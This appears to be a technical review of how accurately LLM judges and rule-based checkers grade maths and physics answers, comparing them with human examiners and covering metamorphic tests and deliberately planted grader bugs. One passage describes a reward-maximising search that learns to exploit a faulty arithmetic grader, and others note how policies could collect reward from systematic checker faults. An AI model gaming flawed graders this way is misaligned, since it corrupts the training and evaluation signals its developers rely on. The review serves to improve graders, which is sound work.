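| | Marks given | Mean error | Mean squared error | Exact match | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
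|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Grader B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 20% | undefined | 0.00 |
| Grader C | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 20% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Mean error is the average distance between the grader's mark and the examiner's, ignoring direction. Mean squared error squares each distance first, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. Exact match is the share of answers that get the same mark from both. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) compares only how the two rank the answers, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

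Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. For pass/fail verdicts it is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For marks, researchers usually use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ mean squared error if the same marks were paired at random)

Grader A gives every answer one mark less than the examiner does, so it still ranks the answers correctly. Grader B has nearly the same mean error, but its marks provide no information about the answers. Grader C matches the examiner's average and spread exactly but ranks the answers in reverse order. A low mean error or a realistic distribution of marks is therefore weak evidence that a grader can tell good answers from bad ones.

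### How far examiners agree

Examiners agree closely when they mark school mathematics with a detailed marking scheme. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second examiner re-marked 50 students' answers without seeing the first marks. The two examiners gave the same mark to 82% of the answers and never differed by two marks or more. The mean squared difference between their marks was 0.18.

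Olympiad proofs leave more room for disagreement. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 flawed proofs by inserting errors into correct ones. Two experts then marked each proof from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical on 58% of the proofs and within one point of each other on 85%, and their weighted kappa was 0.76. None of the 20 models in the study reached that kappa.

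These figures limit how accurate a grader can appear. If two examiners make independent errors of the same size, the mean squared difference between their marks is twice the mean squared error of either one. Even a perfect grader's mean squared difference from one examiner would then be half the difference between the two examiners, or about 0.09 on the school answers and 0.6 on the olympiad proofs.

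Human marks are much less reliable in other subjects. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), trained raters of economics answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria. Marks for physics essays are even less reliable. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used 55 scripts that five experienced markers had graded out of 100. Two markers' scores for the same script differed by 6.8 marks on average, and the average rank correlation between markers was 0.05, so they hardly agreed on which scripts were better.

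Five LLM judges marked the same scripts, and their average mark had a rank correlation of 0.09 with the average human mark. A sixth human marker who agreed with the first five only as much as they agree with each other would be expected to reach about 0.11, so the low correlation doesn't show that the judges were worse than people.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the judges five marked scripts as examples. The mean error of the judges' average mark dropped from 13.4 to 3.2, which is less than the typical difference between two human markers, but the rank correlation stayed near zero. Much like Grader B, the judges had moved towards the average human mark without ranking the scripts any better. Judging by the spread of the human marks, a program that gave every script the average human mark would have had a mean error of about two.

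### Students' answers and models' answers

Mao and colleagues took 16 students' answers to each of 14 high-school exam problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and conic sections, giving 224 answers in all. Four LLM judges received the problem, a transcription of the student's handwriting, and a reference solution with the marks for each step. The judges wrote an analysis before giving a mark. The team also had seven smaller language models write 224 answers to the same problems, and human experts marked these in the same way.

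| Judge | Same mark as examiner: students | Same mark as examiner: models | Off by two or more: students | Off by two or more: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Disagreement between examiners explains little of the graders' error. The lowest mean squared error on students' answers was 2.67, about 30 times what a faultless grader would show because of that disagreement.

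In all the detailed cases that Mao and colleagues print, the automatic grader was too lenient. In one, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The examiner gave 2 marks out of 14 because the rest of the work concerned the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake but awarded 11, crediting the later steps as if they followed from a small slip. Gemini was off by at least two marks on 64 answers, most often because it treated such errors too generously, which happened in 26 of them. The others involved skipped steps or gaps in the logic.

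The prompt may have encouraged some of this leniency. The judges had instructions to focus on understanding and to credit correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better, while the examiners deducted marks for missing steps. But when the team told Gemini to verify each step before marking, the share of answers off by two or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. With two marked answers to the same problem added as examples, Gemini and Qwen still matched the examiners' marks exactly on less than 40% of answers.

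Mao and colleagues suggest that students' mistakes are harder to mark because they are more varied and less like the text that models produce. They measured how strongly a small language model expected the next step in a faulty argument, and the average score was 0.11 for students' arguments and 0.33 for models'. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since they did not vary predictability on its own. The models' columns in the table are more relevant to benchmarks and training, where the answers come from models. In those columns, the best judge was still off by two or more marks on about one answer in eight.

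### What a worked solution adds

The physics study also covers structured questions, all answered by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. One set has 771 questions from Durham University exams, marked by the people who set them. The university does not release the solutions, so the judges marked these answers blind, with only the question and the number of marks available. The other set has 1,151 questions from school exams and textbooks, mostly worth one or two marks. Yeadon and colleagues had the judges mark each of these answers three times: blind, with the official solution, and with a deliberately wrong solution, made for example by changing a sign or a factor of ten. The table gives the mean error as a percentage of the available marks.

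| Judge | Durham exams, blind | School and textbook, blind | With solution | With false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.2 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.6 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |

The Durham judges never had a reference solution, so their results can't show how much one helps. Their errors were higher, probably because the questions were longer, with most worth three to six marks. Their rank correlations with the examiners were still between 0.61 and 0.69, so they could roughly order the answers without a reference.

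On the school and textbook questions, the solution reduced every judge's error. The three human markers had an error of 5.1% on the same questions, but this comparison favours them because the reference mark was their own majority vote. The judges also had to give a mark without written reasoning, which may have made them less accurate.

Giving the judges the solution mainly stopped them from accepting plausible wrong numbers. When marking blind, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One of these answers calculated the force on the bottom of a swimming pool but left out atmospheric pressure. With the solution, only two such cases remained. But the number of answers that all five judges wrongly gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one case, they rejected 9.361 when the reference was 9.4 yards. The prompt with the solution also included an instruction to be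 strict, so the solution may not be the only cause of the extra rejections.

The false solutions show that judges rely heavily on the reference. When the reference solution had an altered result, all five judges gave zero to some fully correct derivations because the derivations' results did not match it. An error in an official solution would have the same effect in ordinary use, and combining several judges would not prevent this.

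### A stronger judge or a better marking scheme

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) varied both the judge and the marking scheme. Two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then marked all the answers. More reasoning effort when answering raised a model's average score by up to 14.3% of full marks, while more effort when judging changed the average mark it gave by at most 0.6%. Stronger, more expensive judges gave almost the same marks.

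Lin removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions and measured the judges' agreement on them by intraclass correlation. This is the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

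Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised marks by 7.4% of full marks, and the judge's reasoning effort began to matter. Judges also lose accuracy on short answers when they have no reference. Grading remained good on the mathematics question and one civics question, presumably because the judges could work out the answers themselves.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment supports. No human examiner marked the answers, so the correlations show whether the judges agreed with each other, not whether they were right. Three of the 12 questions never had an official answer, and only five showed clear differences between the writers.

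Other studies also suggest that a reference solution helps. In the physics study, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest judge, but when given the solution it matched or beat every other judge working without it, except Gemini. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference proof and asked whether each of 200 olympiad proofs deserved at least 6 marks out of 7. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict on 87.5% of proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, with a kappa of zero, while these judges had kappas between 0.65 and 0.72. GPT-OSS cost 32 cents for the whole set and Claude over 32 dollars. Grayzel contrasts these results with a study in which cheap judges had no reference and trailed the best models by about 10% in accuracy.

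The choice of judge also appears to matter, even with a good marking scheme. The judges in Mao and colleagues' study all received the same step-by-step scheme, yet their mean squared errors ranged from 2.67 to 7.57. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave proofs 0.34 marks more on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same marking schemes, and the human marks were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that using a strong model, writing a marking scheme for the problem and combining several verdicts all helped.

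The two groups of studies test different skills in a judge. A reference makes it much easier to recognise a correct answer, which is most of what short exam questions and pass/fail decisions require. Deciding how many marks a flawed argument deserves is harder, and judges differ more on it. Grayzel's results fit this pattern, since the expensive models ranked the 200 proofs slightly better than the cheap ones did, although the sample is small. For someone who has no official answer, getting one is likely to help more than paying for a stronger judge. Adding detail to an existing marking scheme is less certain to help. A stronger model isn't always a better marker either, as GPT-5.2 did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus on students' answers.

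### Judge errors, ambiguity and the marking scale

Grayzel also had three cheap judges (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B) mark a full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, and passed a proof only if all three did. This rule disagreed with the human examiners on 121 proofs, accepting 45 that they had failed and rejecting 76 that they had passed. The examiners had passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs, so the false-positive rate was 6.8% and the false-negative rate 22%.

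Many of the false negatives come from requiring a unanimous vote. The published figures imply that a majority vote would have reduced the number of proofs that the examiners passed but the judges rejected from 76 to 30, since two of the three judges had accepted the other 46. A majority vote would also have raised the false positives from 45 to 107.

The marking scale explains some of the false positives. Examiners could give any mark from 0 to 7, but the prompt allowed the judges only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 6 counted as a pass. Of the 45 false positives, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. A judge that agreed exactly with the examiner and chose the nearest permitted mark would have given all of these a 6. Judges may have overlooked the flaws in some of these answers, so the scale accounts for at most 32 false positives. If it accounts for all 32, the false-positive rate drops to 2%. *Grading Scale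 Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that agreement varied with the scale, and that people and LLM judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10.

That leaves at least 43 disagreements (30 false negatives and 13 false positives) that neither the voting rule nor the scale explains. To see how many disagreements were clear mistakes by the judges, Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-grade 40 of the 121 disputed proofs without seeing any earlier marks.

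| Disputed proofs | Re-graded | GPT-5.5 sided with examiner | GPT-5.5 sided with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner failed, judges passed | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Examiner passed, judges failed | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 18 |

The examiners' actual error rate in the disputed cases could differ from 45%, because GPT-5.5 is another language model and may share the judges' weaknesses. It also used the same prompt and restricted scale, so it could repeat the rounding problem. On the false positives where it sided with the examiner, it gave a 0 or 1, on average 2.9 marks away from the human mark. It agreed that these proofs should fail, but not on how good they were. The sample is also small, so the 45% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60% across all 121 cases.

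GPT-5.5's explanations suggest that some of the disputes are real ambiguities. The disputes often depended on a single decision, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Two competent examiners could disagree about that, and a more capable judge would not settle it unless the marking scheme covered the question. Grayzel withheld the benchmark's marking schemes from the judges and from GPT-5.5, so some of these disputes might disappear if the judges could see the rules the examiners used.

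## Tests built from answers known to be right or wrong

Researchers can test a grader without human labels if they build the answers themselves. They can rewrite a reference by a rule that can't change its value, such as multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number. This turns 1/3 into 12/36, and if the grader rejects 12/36, the rejection is a proven false negative. They can also use a rule that always changes the value, such as adding 1 to a whole number, and any result the grader accepts is then a proven false positive.

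Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026), which applies it to programs that solve logical formulas, describes it as a way both to find test inputs and to determine what the program should do with them. The tester only needs to know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, not the right output for each. Earlier researchers had rewritten questions in this way to test language models, and Xin rewrote answers to test graders.

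A grader's rejection of a rewritten reference proves a grading error only if the rewriting rule is sound. To train CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write up to three alternative forms of each reference. A language model can get the algebra wrong, so someone would have to check these forms before using them as a test. Fixed rules are safer, but they guarantee only that the two answers have the same value. The rewritten answer could still be wrong if, for example, the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms.

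### Four checkers and 43 rewrites

Xin's audit began with a Hugging Face report that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own references. Hugging Face blamed the parsing of LaTeX, the notation models use to typeset mathematics. Xin wanted to find out which forms of answer cause the failures, and took 2,990 references from three collections of maths problems. Sets and intervals were too rare among these, so Xin generated another 2,000 references. Xin then applied 43 rewrites to the references and ran four rule-based checkers on the results, which produced 307,420 verdicts.

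Two of the four checkers are configurations of Math-Verify. One looks for answers in LaTeX, which is the library's default, and the other looks for plain expressions such as "1/3". The third, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, cleans up both answers and tests whether the resulting strings are identical. The fourth is a cascade that compares the answers as strings, then as numbers within a tolerance, and finally with SymPy.

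The table shows the share of equivalent answers that each checker accepted. The first column gives Xin's published rates, and the other two come from recombining the published counts.

| Checker | Published rate | Same 31,266 pairs for all | Without spacing and punctuation rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87% | 78% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87% | 79% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% | 97% |
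| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8% | 42% | 33% |

Xin describes the published rates as results on identical inputs, but the number of reference and rewrite pairs ranges from 22,953 to 31,266 across checkers, because Xin scores each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle. For example, the string normaliser rejects every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but none of these 2,696 rejections count against it. If they did, its rate would fall from 95.2% to 87%, level with the cascade's.

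The mix of rewrites matters even more. Half of the pairs differ only in spacing or punctuation, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. Math-Verify's default configuration rejected 37% of these pairs but less than 3% of the rest, so leaving them out moves it from third place to first. Spacing and punctuation cause 93.0% of its failures, and Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, not difficult mathematics. The weakness is real and probably easy to fix, but the 93.0% depends on how many such rewrites the test contains. If they made up a tenth of the pairs instead of half, they would cause about 59% of the failures.

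Leaving out the generated references also narrows the gap between the highest and lowest published rates from 41 points to 31 (57.5% to 88.3%). Xin writes that the order of the checkers stays the same, but the published rates show the cascade (88.3%) overtaking the string normaliser (87.8%).

Real models don't produce these forms in the same proportions as Xin's test, so none of the rates can be used to correct a benchmark score, and Xin doesn't attempt to. The test is better suited to showing a developer which forms to fix. Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based checker rejected 5% to 14% of a real model's correct answers, depending on the dataset.

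### The effect of configuration

The two Math-Verify configurations disagree on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. Some of this disagreement is by design, because the plain configuration isn't meant to handle several LaTeX forms. But the published counts imply that they still disagree on about 36% of the pairs that both should handle. If a researcher reports using Math-Verify without naming the configuration, readers may not be able to tell how it would grade a given answer.

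Xin treats some other answer forms as matters of specification, because whether a checker should accept them depends on its purpose. For example, models often put the final answer in a LaTeX box. Default Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain configuration accepted 8.0%, and the string normaliser accepted none. This is reasonable for the normaliser, because another program is supposed to extract the answer first. Default Math-Verify also accepted every answer in scientific notation, while the plain configuration and the normaliser accepted none.

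Which forms a checker should handle is a matter of judgement, and Xin has published the decisions so that others can contest them. They matter less to someone using the checker as a reward, because a policy that writes 12/36 gets no reward from the string normaliser, whether or not the developers meant it to handle that form.

The way a training program calls Math-Verify can also change the result. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the Skywork-OR1 reasoning models, calls it crucial to put the reference in a LaTeX box before checking, because parsing it directly can alter the expression. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* (2025), part of a reinforcement-learning library, also puts the reference in a box. The examples that Xin prints have no box around the reference, so Math-Verify's failure rates may be different in these training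 programs. Math-Verify's version seems to matter less, since the Skywork report found only trivial differences between versions 0.5.2 and 0.6.0.

Xin recommends that researchers report a checker's name, version, extraction settings and runtime. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes its checker in detail in an appendix. The checker takes the last boxed answer or, if there is none, looks for the phrase "the final answer is". It never falls back on the last number in the response, which might match the reference by accident. The appendix also lists the normalisation rules, a numerical tolerance of one in a million, and a five-second limit on symbolic comparison.

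### Crashes and coverage

A checker's coverage is the share of answers on which it returns any verdict:

coverage = (acceptances + rejections) ÷ all answers

The cascade accepted 27,299 of the 31,266 equivalent answers (87.3%) and rejected none. It crashed on the other 3,967, which included every unreduced fraction and every set.

Counting crashes as rejections would make the cascade seem to reject every wrong set, even though it also crashes on the correct ones. Xin therefore reports "not applicable" when coverage is zero.

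In training, a crash usually has the same effect as a rejection. NVIDIA's code gives a reward of 0.0 if the checker crashes or runs out of time, the same as for a wrong answer. If the accuracy reward in Hugging Face's training library can't parse the answers, it instead compares them as normalised text, according to the *TRL documentation*. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns a separate error status in some cases, such as when the reference is missing. A training program could use that status to skip the answer instead of penalising it.

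The published counts suggest that the cascade and the string normaliser fail on nearly the same answers, although Xin writes that they fail for opposite reasons, since the cascade crashes and the normaliser rejects. The normaliser rejected about 4,080 of the 31,266 pairs, and the cascade judged only about 110 of those, so the normaliser must have rejected almost everything that made the cascade crash. Telling crashes from rejections helps a developer repair the cascade, but under NVIDIA's reward rule a policy would get zero for either. Some of the crashes may come from the installation. Xin notes that results vary with the version of ANTLR, a parsing package, and a working LaTeX parser should be able to read 12/36.

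### When 10,001 equals 10,000

The cascade's numerical step accepts an answer if it is close enough to the reference relative to their size:

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × the larger of the two numbers, ignoring sign

If the reference is 1,000, the rule allows an error of about 0.1, so the checker rejects 1,001. If the reference is 10,000, the rule allows slightly more than 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. With a reference of one million, an answer can be wrong by 100 and still pass.

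Xin gave the checkers 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287. The cascade's false-positive rate, 16.0%, is therefore the share of references that were at least 10,000. It would be zero on an exam whose answers are all below 1,000, and 100% on a set of counting problems whose answers are all at least 10,000. A relative tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, so a checker could keep it for those and compare whole numbers exactly.

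Published code contains the same tolerance. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, adapted from the official evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, uses a relative tolerance of one in ten thousand. To allow for percentages, it also accepts a number 100 times larger or smaller than the reference. If the reference is 50, both 0.5 and 5,000 pass, even when the question doesn't involve a percentage.

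Such faults may have little effect on ordinary answers. When Huang and colleagues ran a Qwen-Math checker on real responses from four datasets, its precision rounded to 1.00 on each, meaning almost none of the answers it accepted were wrong. But the faults are systematic, so a policy that confuses percentages with fractions would get full reward for the mistake every time.

### Generated answers and planted bugs

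Xin looked for errors in existing checkers, while Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted bugs in graders and measured how well generated answers exposed them. This is a form of fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many altered inputs to find its faults. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each of three graders, ran both on the same answers, and recorded where their results differed. The graders covered simple arithmetic, short Python programs and tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to another program.

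The planted bugs fall into a few classes. Some graders look for the answer in the wrong part of a response or overlook contradictory final answers. Others check the form of a tool call but not its contents, run too few tests on a program, or allow too much numerical error.

| Grader | Wrong answers per run | False-positive rate, faulty version | False-positive rate, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
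| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray chose both the bugs and the answers that trigger them, so these rates, averaged over ten runs, don't show how common such bugs are. The strict versions' zeros are unsurprising because those versions contain a check for each planted bug. In these runs, the tool-call and Python sets had no correct answers, so they couldn't show whether the strict graders reject correct ones.

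Adding the checks one at a time shows how much each one helps. The faulty arithmetic grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, rejecting contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. For tool calls, checking the values passed to the other program helped most, cutting acceptances from 374 to 187 out of 500.

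Ray also ran some of the generated answers through existing software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of 60 wrong ones. Those ten contained the right value in prose but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on the required format. A stricter SymPy-based checker accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The difference in acceptance rates, 50% against 40%, consists entirely of Math-Verify's false positives, though Ray treats the lower rate as a sign that strictness has a drawback.

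The third program, the format validator jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them either. Its false-positive rate of zero is therefore an example of the coverage problem.

Ray tested whether optimizing for reward would find the bugs by running a simple search that kept and altered the answer templates that scored well. With the faulty arithmetic grader, the average reward reached 0.97, while the strict grader accepted about 15% of the same answers. The search used a fixed pool of templates and no language model, so its results don't predict how often a real policy would find such a bug.

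*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects that developers found in their own graders for a programming benchmark. Of these, 24 caused false negatives and only 2 caused false positives. The count may understate false positives, because a correct program that fails attracts more attention than a wrong one that passes. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. They also ran the reference program through the grader for it, which is the simplest constructed test, since the reference should always pass.

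### Swapping the reference

Researchers can test an LLM judge by changing the reference while keeping the response the same. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaces the original reference with a different answer and checks whether the verdict changes. If "correct" means "agrees with the reference", a response that matched the original reference should now fail, and one that matches the new reference should pass.

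*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes a similar test on tool calls. The researchers changed only the correct value in a reference text, replacing it with a wrong one. Across four judges and two benchmarks, acceptance of the correct value fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and acceptance of the wrong value rose by 20 to 58 points. The judges relied on the reference to very different degrees. A judge that relies more on its own knowledge can catch some reference errors but may also overrule a correct reference.

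## Error rates on answers that models actually produce

To learn how often a grader errs in practice, researchers have to test it on answers that models produce rather than on rewritten references. They sample these answers, run the grader on them and compare its verdicts with labels they trust more. These labels usually come from a stronger language model or another program, and people check at most a small sample.

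### Rule-based checkers on 8,000 responses

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two responses to each question, for 8,000 responses in all. Four models wrote the responses. Two, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, give short solutions. The other two, Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, reason at length before answering.

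GPT-4o labelled each extracted answer as equivalent to the reference or not. Two people then labelled 1,000 responses with the same instructions, 200 from each of the four datasets and 200 from a fifth set of general-science questions. Their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (kappa 0.93). GPT-4o received only the extracted answer, not the whole response, so its labels may miss extraction errors.

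The table gives the false-negative rates of three rule-based checkers on responses from the larger R1-based model, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The checker from VERL, a reinforcement-learning library, mostly compares strings, while Qwen-Math and Math-Verify can parse LaTeX. Qwen-Math and Math-Verify average 92% and 93% recall on the mathematics questions. Huang and colleagues summarise the mathematics results as an average recall of 86%, but only VERL's average is that low. All three checkers did worst on the general-science questions, where they rejected around half of the correct answers. These questions cover fields such as physics and finance, and their answers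 are less uniform. Label errors can't explain a rejection rate that high, because GPT-4o's labels had an F1 of 0.95 against the human labels on those questions.

Precision was between 99% and 100% on mathematics and at least 98% on science. The false-positive rate can be estimated using a baseline in which Huang and colleagues guessed at random on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. On Skywork-OR1, the guesses had a precision of 18%, so about 18% of those rejected answers were correct. Together with the recall, this implies that nearly two-thirds of the Skywork responses were correct and that Math-Verify accepted about 2% of the wrong ones. That is probably a handful of responses, and GPT-4o's mistakes could account for some of them.

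### Why checkers misjudge stronger models more

Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the correct answers from the two R1-based models and a larger share of those from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that the stronger models solve complex questions that the weaker ones can't, and that rules often fail on the answers to such questions. One of their examples asks at how many points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The checker rejected the response n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, even though it equals the reference, the binomial coefficient "n choose 4".

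To see how this raises the false-negative rate, suppose a test has 500 easy questions whose answers are whole numbers and 500 hard ones whose answers are long expressions. The checker accepts 98% of correct answers to the easy questions and 80% of correct answers to the hard ones, whichever model wrote them.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions solved | 450 | 490 |
| Hard questions solved | 50 | 400 |
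| Correct answers accepted | 481 | 800 |
| False-negative rate | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| True score | 50% | 89% |
| Measured score | 48% | 80% |

The checker grades both models the same way on every question, but it understates the strong model's score by nine points and the weak model's by two. A false-negative rate measured on one model therefore can't be used to correct the score of a much stronger model.

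The stronger models may also phrase their answers in more varied ways. Each model solved a different set of questions, so an average over all correct answers mixes this effect with the effect of harder questions. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the models only on questions that all four solved.

Some indirect evidence suggests that graders make more errors on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite results for a grader without references, which rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A grader without a reference has to solve the problem itself, so difficulty should affect it more than it affects a grader that compares two answers.

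### What 38.5% measures

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited only answers that a checker had rejected, and is the source of the 38% that Cai and colleagues present as a false-negative rate. A seven-billion-parameter model from the same R1-based family wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The team graded them with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, and kept 226,000 rejected responses that had a boxed answer.

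Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, then re-graded the rejected responses against the references. Xu and colleagues counted a response as a false negative only if both models accepted it, and found 87,000 false negatives, or 38.5% of the rejected responses. They checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one. This suggests that nearly all the false negatives they counted are real, but it doesn't measure how many correct responses one or both models wrongly rejected, so 38.5% may be too low.

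The false-negative rate also depends on how many responses the checker accepts. The next table applies the same 38.5% to 1,000 responses, assuming that every accepted response is correct.

| Accepted | Rejected | Correct but rejected | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 347 | 78% |
| 500 | 500 | 193 | 27.8% |
| 774 | 226 | 87 | 10% |
| 900 | 100 | 39 | 4% |

If the checker accepts 500 of the 1,000 responses, there are 500 + 193 = 693 correct responses, and 193 of 693 is 27.8%.

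The row with 774 acceptances is the closest to the actual audit. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, and the checker rejected 226,000 that had a boxed answer. If it accepted all the others, its false-negative rate was about 10%. The actual rate was probably a little higher, because some of the others had no boxed answer. That is close to what Huang and colleagues found on mathematics, even though 38.5% looks far worse. Xu and colleagues' abstract describes the 38.5% as a share of all model responses, which would mean about 380,000 false negatives instead of 87,000.

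The share of rejections that are mistaken varies widely between studies. In Huang and colleagues' data, random guessing puts it at 7% to 24% for Math-Verify, depending on the dataset. Cai and colleagues rechecked a sample of rejected answers during two training runs using TinyV, a small judge that Xu and colleagues had built to recover wrongly rejected answers. TinyV overturned 23% of the sampled rejections in one run and 27% in the other, and its verdict alone decided which rejections counted as mistakes.

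Differences in language caused most of the false negatives in the audit, for example when the reference or the answer contained ordinary words. Formatting was the second most common cause, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality, was the third. Grok 3 mini assigned these categories. Among problems from one source, CN_K12, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

### Rules and judges on the same answers

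Cai and colleagues graded 500 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one for each problem in MATH-500, with a rule-based checker and with an LLM judge.

| Grader | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| LLM judge | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

These percentages are shares of all 500 responses, so the error rates within the correct responses and within the wrong ones are higher. Cai and colleagues report that this model scores 52% on MATH-500. If 52% of these responses were correct, the judge would have rejected 31% of the correct responses and accepted 70% of the wrong ones, and the checker would have rejected 20% of the correct ones.

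These counts imply that the judge's verdicts were almost worthless, however many of the responses were correct:

J = 1 − (168 ÷ wrong responses) − (81 ÷ correct responses)

J is highest, at only 0.035, when about 205 of the 500 responses (41%) are correct. At 52% correct, it is slightly below zero.

Both graders made some obvious errors. The checker rejected 0.028672 when the reference was 448/15625, which is exactly equal. On a problem whose answer is −50, the judge accepted a response that miscopied the problem and then repeatedly wrote empty answer boxes. The test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning, and if the model often produced such text, that may have inflated the judge's false positives.

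The judge may also have lacked the reference. Cai and colleagues say their LLM verifier receives the problem and the model's solution, and they don't list the reference among its inputs. If the verifier worked that way in this test, the test compared a checker that had the answer with a judge that had to work it out. They also don't say where the true labels came from, so it is hard to tell how many of the 168 false positives were real errors.

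Huang and colleagues compare graders more fairly, because they gave every grader the reference answer. The table averages their results over the four mathematics datasets, again on responses from the 32-billion-parameter model. The second column is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate.

| Grader | Correct responses rejected | Acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 7.1% | 0.5% |
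| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (judge) | 23.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (judge) | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (judge) | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| general-verifier (trained) | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Math-Verify, then Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 1.2% | 0.9% |

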